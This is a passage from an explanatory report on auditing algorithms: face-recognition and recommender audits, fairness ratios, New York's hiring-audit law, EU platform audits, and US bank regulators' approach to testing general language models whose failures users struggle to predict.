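| Microsoft | 20.8 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Face++ | 34.5 percent | 4.1 percent |
| IBM | 34.7 percent | 17.0 percent |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 percent |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 percent |

All three companies from the first audit had improved. The two newly audited companies did about as badly as those three had at first, which suggests that the audit caused much of the improvement. The three companies may have improved more on photos like those in the audit than on others.

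A personalised feed shows different things to different people, so auditors create bots that imitate users. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots, 60 for each of six political groups from far left to far right. Each bot had a new account with its own phone number and a common American name, so that Google would not detect it. The bots watched videos typical of their group, and the researchers recorded what YouTube recommended after each video.

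The groups' feeds may differ because one side's videos are more popular, even if the algorithm favours neither side. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* therefore estimated what the bots would have seen if recommendations had depended only on views, likes, shares and similar figures. The Republican skew in the recommendations remained after accounting for these figures. TikTok may also use signals that outsiders can't observe, such as how long people watch.

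Bots also imitate people imperfectly. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* notes that only researchers who work for YouTube can see its data on user activity, and many early audits used accounts with no viewing history. Volunteers can fill part of the gap by donating their data, usually through a browser plug-in. Only two of the YouTube studies covered by *Systematic review* had followed real users this way. In 2023 Annie Chen and colleagues reported that, among 1,181 volunteers, a small group accounted for most viewing of extremist channels, and many in that group already subscribed to those channels. But donated data can't show what the volunteers would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else.

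Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). Four bots first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then continued with the user's history, while the others followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation or picking a random video from the homepage. If, for example, 40 percent of the first bot's later videos are highly partisan, compared with 25 percent of the rule-following bots' videos, then the user chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have given her.

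The researchers found that pattern on average, and it was strongest for people who watched a lot of partisan content. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan lean within about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly. This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's algorithm drives most users towards extremes, at least since the company changed it in 2019. It is weaker evidence about people who pick the most partisan video from every list of recommendations, since none of the bots did that.

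### Comparing approval rates

With data on real decisions, auditors can compare how a system treats different groups. Suppose a lender approves 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women:

adverse impact ratio = lower approval rate / higher approval rate = 40 / 50 = 0.8

This lender's ratio is exactly four-fifths, or 0.8. Federal guidelines on hiring treat any lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but the agency that enforces them calls this a rule of thumb, and it is not the legal test for discrimination.

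The ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. If 100 men and 100 women applied, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six if the lender treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, chance would almost never produce such a gap. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women has a comfortable approval ratio of 0.92, but it refuses women five times as often as men.

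The ratio also doesn't account for whether borrowers repay. If approved women default much less often than approved men, the lender may be holding women to a higher standard. If they default equally often, the gap may reflect a difference in risk. Auditors need outcomes to investigate this, but outcomes don't always settle the dispute. Verma and colleagues cite the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS as having revealed systemic racial bias. Among defendants not charged with a new offence within two years, the program had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. COMPAS's maker replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both findings can be true, and if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards. Auditors therefore have to say which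 standard they are applying and why.

### Audits that used outcomes

The choice of outcome mattered most in an audit of a score that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) obtained one hospital's records on about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients. The score predicted medical costs about equally well for both groups, so a validator who compared predicted with actual costs would have passed it.

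But the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care, so the score rated them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score would raise the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 18 to 47 percent. The developer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost and health, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent.

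Robert Bartlett and colleagues (2022) looked for discrimination in American mortgage prices. Lenders can normally defend a higher rate by pointing to a higher risk of default. But when Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantees a loan, the guarantee covers losses from default, and the lender pays a fee for it based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. If two borrowers in the same cell of the fee table pay different rates, default risk shouldn't explain the difference. The researchers found that Black and Latino borrowers paid more than comparable white borrowers, and estimated the extra cost at over $450 million a year across the loans they studied. On loans guaranteed by Fannie and Freddie, the gap was about as large at online lenders that relied on algorithms as at other lenders.

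One possible explanation is that minority borrowers compare fewer offers and lenders charge more where they face less competition. Borrowers can also trade upfront fees against the interest rate. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo reported in 2021 that differences in these fees offset the differences in rates in a sample of federally insured mortgages. An audit of interest rates alone can therefore overstate the gap in what borrowers pay.

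In November 2019 a software developer complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit characteristics had received similar results, but spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories. The department also criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

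The finding is stronger evidence than the couple's experience because the department could compare applicants with similar credit files. But it does not show that women as a group received the same limits as men. If women more often have thin credit files because the family's accounts are in their husbands' names, a lender could treat similar files alike and still give women less credit.

### New York's hiring audits

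Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year and publish a summary, including the impact ratios. Employers may keep using a tool whatever its ratios are. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

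For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if a hiring tool replaces human judgment or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers using the same software can therefore reasonably disagree about whether they need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

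Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant win a larger sum in court. Wright and colleagues cite interviews from a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), in which several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

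Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found at least one such ratio in 53 percent of the 116 audits they collected. The two results are compatible because a report contains many ratios. The 13 different reports in the earlier study had about 30 each. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of reports that size would include at least one.

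Many of the ratios are a poor measure of how an employer uses the tool. Employers may pool their data with that of other users, so an employer's published audit could include hardly any of its own applicants. For tools that give scores, the law bases the ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. About 16 percent of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in some of these the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function.

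In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be between 27 and 60 percent, and its ratio to the men's rate between 0.53 and 1.2. If all missing applicants belonged to one group, as in this example, 70 percent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers consider this unlikely. If the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share falls to 28 percent.

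The city relied on complaints to enforce the law. The state comptroller audited this enforcement and called it ineffective in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's hotline misdirected 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The city has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including one to ask companies to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

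### Europe's platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies to far fewer companies, so each is harder to overlook. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors check, among other things, whether the company has properly assessed and reduced the risks its recommender poses to users and public debate. There is no agreed way to measure this, so an auditor may judge the company's procedures more than the effects of its feed. The company also chooses its auditor, as it does for financial audits.

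Since October 2025, the act has allowed other researchers to request a platform's internal data to study such risks, if a national regulator has vetted them. Platforms must also give researchers access to data that is already public. The internal data could eventually include the records of user activity that YouTube's outside auditors have lacked.

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it imposed the first fine under the act, €120 million on X, partly for obstructing researchers' access. The fine also covered X's blue checkmarks and its records of advertisements, but not the effects of its ranking. A preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 came closer to those effects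 because it concerned features that the Commission considered addictive, including the recommender.

### When lenders no longer have to answer for unequal effects

Disparate impact is the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. It gave American lenders a strong reason to calculate approval ratios and look for fairer models. In April 2025, an executive order made disparate-impact cases a low priority for federal agencies, and that July the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact. Since July 2026, Regulation B has no longer supported disparate-impact claims.

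Intentional discrimination remains illegal. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States can also act. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, after alleging that it had failed to test its lending model for unequal effects. The model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Auditors can still calculate the same ratios for car loans or credit cards, but a federal regulator is now much less likely to act on them.

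### Why some audits worked better than others

The audit of the health score led to a correction, while New York's hiring audits have mostly produced documents that are hard to interpret. They differed on five conditions:

| Condition | Health-risk score | New York hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed task | Selecting patients for one care programme | Employers use the same tool for different jobs and with different cut-offs |
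| A measurable outcome | Number of chronic illnesses | Selection rates, with no data on how well people did the job |
| A stable version | One score throughout the study | Often unclear whether a tool changed between yearly audits |
| Comparable cases | Black and white patients with the same score | Pooled applicants, some of unknown race or sex |
| Someone with access and a duty to act | The hospital had the records, and the developer helped to revise the score | Auditors often cannot see the supplier's model, and the city rarely looked |

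The developer of the health score cooperated even though it had no clear legal duty to act, but auditors cannot count on such cooperation. Kim and colleagues note that audits of AI rarely lead to accountability, partly because auditors focus on a model's output and pay too little attention to the organisation that runs it. In the Apple Card case, by contrast, the regulator had the power to demand the bank's data and a duty to enforce the law.

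## Can people judge a general system from its record on some tasks?

The hospital used its health score for one task, so auditors knew which outcomes to compare it with. A person using a large language model chooses its tasks, often because the model has already done similar ones well.

People judge their colleagues' general ability from their record on some tasks, and they are usually right. An accountant who can combine the books of five companies can also add up a column of figures, because she learned to add first. She also tends to know when a question is beyond her. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) write in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of how AI compares with human experts, that current models lack this sense of their own limits. A language model also didn't have to master addition before accountancy, so its success at the harder task is weaker evidence that it can do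 the easier one.

### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people get from what they have seen a model do to what they expect of it. To measure it, they asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. For example, someone might give the model a 60 percent chance on a question about metabolism, then lower it to 40 percent after seeing it get a chemistry question wrong. The drop of 20 percentage points measures how much she generalised from chemistry to metabolism.

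The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so they trained software to find pairs that would, and used those pairs more often. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that had not, the software could tell them apart 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a method that used only whether the earlier answer was right. People therefore generalise in consistent ways. They also seem to learn more from failure, since the software predicted a change of mind after 46 percent of wrong answers and 32 percent of right ones.

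These expectations were often wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered a question about consumer spending correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also worked out which position one football player held after a series of swaps, then got an almost identical question about her teammate wrong.

### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. B is at least as good as A on every question, but a user may correctly conclude that A can only do arithmetic and wrongly conclude that B can do all mathematics.

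Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind. She gives A only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. She gives B all 300 questions and gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful to her. If it does five times as much harm, A is worth 100 and B is worth 200 − 500 = −300.

To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers scored how well people's expectations fitted eight of them. If *b* is the chance that a person gives the model, each question earns

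*b* if the model is right, and α × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong

The weight α is higher when mistakes are more serious. A person with weight α should use the model only if she is at least α / (1 + α) sure that its answer is correct, which is 50 percent for α = 1 and 99 percent for α = 99. The score is the total divided by the highest possible total, so a perfect score is 1.

| Model | 50 percent sure | 90 percent sure | 95 percent sure | 99 percent sure |
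|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50 percent threshold and the worst at 99 percent. But the differences on the right of the table are small, and each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and software estimates of people's beliefs. At 99 percent, nearly all of the score depends on questions that the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 or 0.392 means that people would have given the model slightly over a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly. Getting fewer questions wrong does not improve GPT-4's score. The result is therefore good evidence that people could predict GPT-4's mistakes no better than a much weaker model's, but not that they would have suffered more mistakes by using GPT-4.

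### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

People in the survey had seen only one answer. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants. About two thirds of them could question GPT-4 as they worked, and the rest had no AI. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks on which AI helps and tasks on which it does harm. The researchers call it jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person can be on different sides of it.

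About half of the consultants developed a new shoe, in 18 steps from first ideas to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more steps and worked about 25 percent faster, and graders rated their answers about 30 percent higher. The other half advised a company on which of its brands could grow most. Details in notes from interviews with company staff changed the answer, though a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed.

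| Group, brand task | Correct | Coherence of the advice, 1 to 10 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5 percent | 5.9 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6 percent | 6.9 | 31 |
| GPT-4 and a short course on using it | 60.0 percent | 7.3 | 26 |

These were professionals doing familiar work, and they could have ignored GPT-4 without penalty. The course may have made things worse by making people more confident, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

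The experiment had only one task outside the frontier, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would fail. One of them, Ethan Mollick, writes in One Useful Thing's *centaurs and cyborgs* that such a task was hard to find. No consultant did both the shoe task and the brand task. The results therefore show that consultants couldn't tell by looking at the brand task that GPT-4 would fail at it, but not that earlier success with GPT-4 had misled them.

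### Mistakes on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a level of difficulty, as judged by people, below which language models make no errors. If one existed, users would need to check only the answers to harder questions. They tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a timetable, and rated each item by how hard people expected it to be. The models made more errors on harder items, but they made some at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items.

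Newer models also declined fewer questions. Suppose an old model gets 40 of 100 questions right, declines 50 and gets 10 wrong, while a new one gets 70 right, declines 2 and gets 28 wrong. The new one is much more accurate overall, but 29 percent of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 20 percent for the old one. Zhou and colleagues also had people mark the models' answers, and these people often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as hard. They marked reliably only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

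Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of similar failures by models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though they call these examples anecdotal. Some of the original weaknesses have since disappeared. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 models averaged 100 percent on addition but did badly on tasks that need visual search, such as counting zeros, which economists consider less demanding for people than addition.

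### How uneven are current models?

The gap between people and models is largest on visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 problems, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, solved 10.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Three people are a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to depend on which people took the test.

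On text tasks, the gaps in a system's ability are smaller and harder to find. *BrainBench* (2026) gave eight models 100 questions meant to be trivial for people. All eight failed three of the questions every time and solved ten others every time, and one category contained questions of both kinds. A user who sorted her questions by category would therefore still face the reference-class problem that philosophers raise about reliability. The researchers didn't test the questions on people, so some may be less trivial than they look.

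Competence also varies with the length of a task. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord, who found that test results fit a model in which the risk of failure is constant over time. If a system completes half of all tasks that take a person *h* hours, its chance of completing one that takes *t* hours is then

0.5^(*t* / *h*)

If success falls exponentially with task length, a system that completes half of all two-hour tasks would complete 71 percent of one-hour tasks and 6 percent of eight-hour ones. It would reach 99 percent only on tasks of less than two minutes. The drop may be steeper than that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models that succeed half the time on 2.5-hour tasks succeed less than a quarter of the time on four-hour ones, where an exponential fall would give 33 percent. A person who does an hour's work well can usually do a day's,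 so users may expect too much of a system they have tried only on short tasks.

Researchers disagree on whether stronger models fail in more human ways. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared wrong answers to abstract visual puzzles and found that weaker models' errors were easier to tell apart from people's. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), small models trained to reason step by step tended to struggle with the same deliberately confusing code as people did, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while other models showed almost no such link. But *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87 and 90 percent on everyday causal reasoning, compared with 71 percent for people, and that their answers matched the human pattern less well than those of some weaker models. A user's sense of what is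 difficult probably helps somewhat in predicting a model's errors, but these results don't show that it helps more as models improve.

### Do people check the answers?

A user who can't predict a system's mistakes can still look for them afterwards. In a 2025 survey cited by Margondai and colleagues, 319 people in office and professional jobs described 936 times they had used generative AI. The more confident they were in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. Automation bias could explain this, but so could users having learned which tasks they could safely leave to the AI. The survey relied on people's own accounts and can't separate the two explanations.

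Lawyers have a strong reason to check AI output, because courts can punish them for false citations. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a database of about 2,300 incidents of AI hallucination in legal cases. This count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, and it would rise with use even if lawyers checked as carefully as before. American Bar Association guidance tells lawyers to check in proportion to the tool and the task. Williams objects that they can't, because no one has measured how often each tool fails at each legal task.

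Some errors are also easier to find by checking than others. A lawyer can look up each of the 12 cases cited in a draft and find that one doesn't exist. But if the draft leaves out the precedent that decides the dispute, nothing on the page shows that it's missing, so she can find it only by doing the research again.

An agent makes checking harder still, because it acts as well as writes. Suppose a programmer's agent asks her to approve 200 commands a day, and one in 2,000 would do damage. Reading each for 20 seconds would take her more than an hour a day, and she would typically go about two weeks before seeing a bad one. Dell'Acqua's earlier model of recruiters predicts that she will stop reading once the risk seems smaller than the effort, although his experiment involved job applications rather than commands. Her record of safe approvals is also poor evidence about unfamiliar kinds of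 command, such as a request to delete a database after a hundred harmless edits to a text file.

### Fluent and confident answers

Readers often treat good writing as a sign of good thinking, but GPT-4 made it a less reliable sign in the consultants' advice. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, graders rated the advice of those who used GPT-4 about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for coherence than the advice of those without AI. The graders didn't know the right answer and weren't told to look for it. The experiment shows that AI made wrong advice look better, but it doesn't show that a client would have followed that advice more often.

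A model's stated confidence could help users if it were lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models mostly gave their confidence as 80 to 100 percent, whether they were right or not. They also cite work that attributes this to how developers train and test models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the test deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would average −0.125 points, and "I don't know" would score better.

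### Can practice or better models close the gap?

Users may learn a system's weak spots by working with it. The recruiters with the poorer AI got better at using it, and people in the survey by Vafa and colleagues reacted more to failures than to successes. But users can learn only from failures they notice, and when a record is spread over many tasks, they see few answers on each. By the rule of three, a system that has answered 300 similar questions correctly probably has a failure rate of at most about 1 percent. If those 300 answers are instead spread evenly over 30 unrelated tasks, the user has seen only ten on each, and the system could still fail at any one task about a quarter of the time.

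What a user learns about one model may also not apply to another, or may go out of date. The successes of the six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* overlapped only weakly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested three leading models in April 2026 on 200 puzzles of each of three kinds, and the models solved none. In October, newer models almost always solved hard puzzles of one kind, a sudoku variant called Snowflake, but did much worse on another. The October puzzles came from a different set, so the comparison is rough. Still, a user who decided in April that models couldn't solve such puzzles would have been wrong about at least one kind by October.

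The better argument for optimism is that the more reliable a system is, the less people need to predict where it will fail. If a system is right 99 percent of the time on the tasks a user gives it, she can use it for all of them without knowing where it fails and still benefit overall, as long as the harm from a mistake is less than 99 times the benefit of a right answer. That is probably reliable enough for drafting routine emails, but not for prescribing drugs, where one mistake can outweigh thousands of correct answers.

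The 99 percent also has to hold for the tasks she gives it next. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody used the earliest language models for addition, because the models plainly couldn't add. Errors in short sums began to matter only after people had seen models add long numbers correctly and started to rely on them as calculators.

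## Which audit methods fail when a system becomes general?

An auditor who tests a language model this year doesn't know what people will use it for next year. Suppose a bank buys an assistant to answer staff questions about its holiday policy and tests it on those questions. Six months later, loan officers are pasting in applicants' bank statements and asking whether the income looks steady. Nobody has changed the software, but the audit doesn't cover this new use.

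The audit of the hospital's health score worked partly because the score had a fixed task, a measurable outcome, a stable version and comparable patients. An audit of a language model may have none of these.

### When the task isn't fixed

By the rule of three, 30,000 correct readings in a row support the claim that a label scanner misreads fewer than 1 label in 10,000. That is one claim about one kind of task. An assistant that handles ten kinds of document, ten kinds of request and ten languages has 1,000 combinations. If success at one is no evidence about the others, each needs its own 30,000 trials:

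1,000 × 30,000 = 30,000,000

Running 30 million trials at one cent each would cost $300,000, which may be affordable. But if an expert needs a minute to check each answer, checking them all would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work. Coverage on this scale is realistic only where software can check the answers, as it can for sums. The standard is also hard to meet. A model that fails only once in 100,000 answers, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still make at least one mistake on about 260 of the 1,000 kinds.

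For some purposes, an auditor can pool results from different kinds of request. If she draws 30,000 requests at random from those that staff actually make and every answer is right, the failure rate on that mix is probably below 1 in 10,000. Her sample is much less informative about rare requests. A kind that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the total will appear about 30 times. If the assistant fails at it 5 percent of the time, there is still about a one in five chance that all 30 answers are right. If it never fails at anything else, its overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000. That rate would rise to 1 in 200 if this kind of request grew to a tenth of the total.

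### When no outcome arrives

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. Nothing comparable happens after a model summarises a loan file, so somebody has to grade the summary, and graders make mistakes too. Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of wrong answers and rejects 2 percent of right ones. If a share *p* of the answers is wrong, the share she rejects is

0.8 × *p* + 0.02 × (1 − *p*)

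Suppose a human grader rejects 80 percent of wrong answers and 2 percent of right ones. If 1 percent of the answers are wrong, she rejects 2.8 percent of them all, and about seven in ten of those she rejects are right. If a new version halves the error rate, her rejections fall only to 2.4 percent. She would have to grade about 26,000 answers from each version to have a good chance of noticing the improvement. Grading with a second language model costs less, but that model also makes mistakes, and some may be the same ones the first model makes.

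The rules for bank models are designed for outputs that a bank can compare with outcomes. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". This definition covers a predicted default rate but not a letter explaining a fee.

### When the version keeps changing

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen and colleagues asked two versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. The March version was right 84 percent of the time and the June version 51 percent, although both had the same product name. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported the same year that changing only a prompt's format, such as its spacing and punctuation, could move one small model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models may be less sensitive.

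A bank's system usually includes more than a model. It may also have standing instructions, a search tool, a collection of documents and a filter on the answers. If the model and these four other parts each change four times a year, at different times, the system changes about every 18 days, and an annual audit would describe a version that existed for less than three weeks.

A bank can slow this down by paying for a version of the model fixed at a certain date. Some suppliers offer this, but suppliers also retire old versions. A model that the bank runs on its own computers stays the same for as long as the bank wants, though it may be less capable.

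### When identical cases get different answers

When a paired test gives a scorecard two applications that differ in one detail, any difference in the result comes from that detail. A language model's output often has some randomness. Suppose a model approves a certain file 70 percent of the time, whatever the applicant's age. An older and a younger applicant with that file would then get different decisions in 42 percent of tests by chance. An auditor needs about 1,400 applications from each age group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of five percentage points in approval rates.

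The auditor also has to control for things that wouldn't affect a scorecard. In 2025 David Rozado gave 22 language models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. They picked the woman about 57 percent of the time. They also picked whichever candidate came first in the prompt about 63 percent of the time, so a test that always listed the women first would have greatly overstated the preference for women. Auditors can deal with both problems by running more tests and shuffling the order. Finding comparable cases among open conversations is much harder, because customers don't phrase the same problem in the same way or ask the same follow-up questions.

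### How American bank supervisors responded

When bank supervisors replaced their guidance on models in April 2026, they left out general systems. A footnote in the new guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to work out the right controls through their existing risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of machine learning, so it applies to a scorecard that rejects an applicant but not to a chatbot that summarises her file for the loan officer. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves.

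The old approach would have been awkward to apply to chatbots. SR 26-2 says that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk and that a bank should consider further analysis when it extends a model's use, but an employee can extend a chatbot's use just by typing a new kind of question.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its examiners, announced in a bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence and implies no particular level of ability. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest. The framework's 16 components range from a system's permitted uses to internal audit.

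The main principle of the OCC's framework is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that examiners can consider seven factors, including how much the system does on its own and whether anyone can reverse its decisions. The framework also sorts uses into four tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second.

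Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the framework, the scope, frequency and independence of a bank's validation may depend on how fast a system changes, how much its outputs vary and how far it relies on outside models. Steptoe adds that validating such systems once may not be enough. According to National Law Review, the framework encourages tests for invented facts, vulnerability to hostile inputs and different answers to similar prompts.

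Suppliers are a particular concern because they can add AI to a product that a bank already uses. The framework suggests that banks consider whether a supplier must give advance notice of important changes, and whether they have the right to test, restrict or stop its system. Without advance notice, customers may start using a new version before the bank can test it.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It also sets no fixed controls for each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. One bank could test a lending model on 300 applications and another on 30,000 without either breaching the framework.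 The OCC plans to update this "living document" regularly, which is sensible for technology that changes this fast, but examiners must still judge how much testing is enough.

### Testing one use at a time

A bank that limits what a model is allowed to do doesn't have to audit everything the model could do. It could fix the prompt and the model version, supply only mortgage files, and accept only three answers: approve, refuse or refer to a person. Ordinary software can discard any other output. The auditor then needs 30,000 trials instead of 30 million, and 40 such uses would need 1.2 million. Once enough of the loans have run for some years, the bank can also compare the model's recommendations with what borrowers repaid.

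The OCC's framework, as quoted by Mayer Brown, supports this approach. It says a bank may define a system's limits "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". A use approved for internal research may need another review before customers see the results. Activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. That last provision is useful because staff who get good answers to untested questions would otherwise be encouraged to keep asking them.

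In 2024 Donald Bowen and colleagues tested language models by changing the race and credit score on 1,000 real American mortgage applications, making 6,000 versions. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Among applicants with a credit score of 640, the approval rate was about 95 percent for white applicants and under 80 percent for Black applicants. An instruction to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and narrowed the gap in interest rates.

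The researchers found a fault, tried a remedy and measured the improvement, much as in a successful audit of a narrow system. But they tested whether the models treated equal applicants equally, not whether approved borrowers would repay.

Audits of hiring show why each use needs its own test. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three open models that matched CVs to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests and women's names in 11 percent. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. These models scored women higher than similar men, but scored Black men lower. The studies used different models and tasks, so both can be right, but an employer could not have predicted either result from the other.

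An and colleagues estimated that the differences in scores could change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. If an employer selects 50 percent of one group and 47 percent of another, the adverse impact ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. Among 100,000 applicants from the second group, that three-point gap would mean 3,000 fewer selected. A paired test with enough CVs can therefore detect a bias that New York's published ratios would not flag.

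### Where one-use testing breaks down

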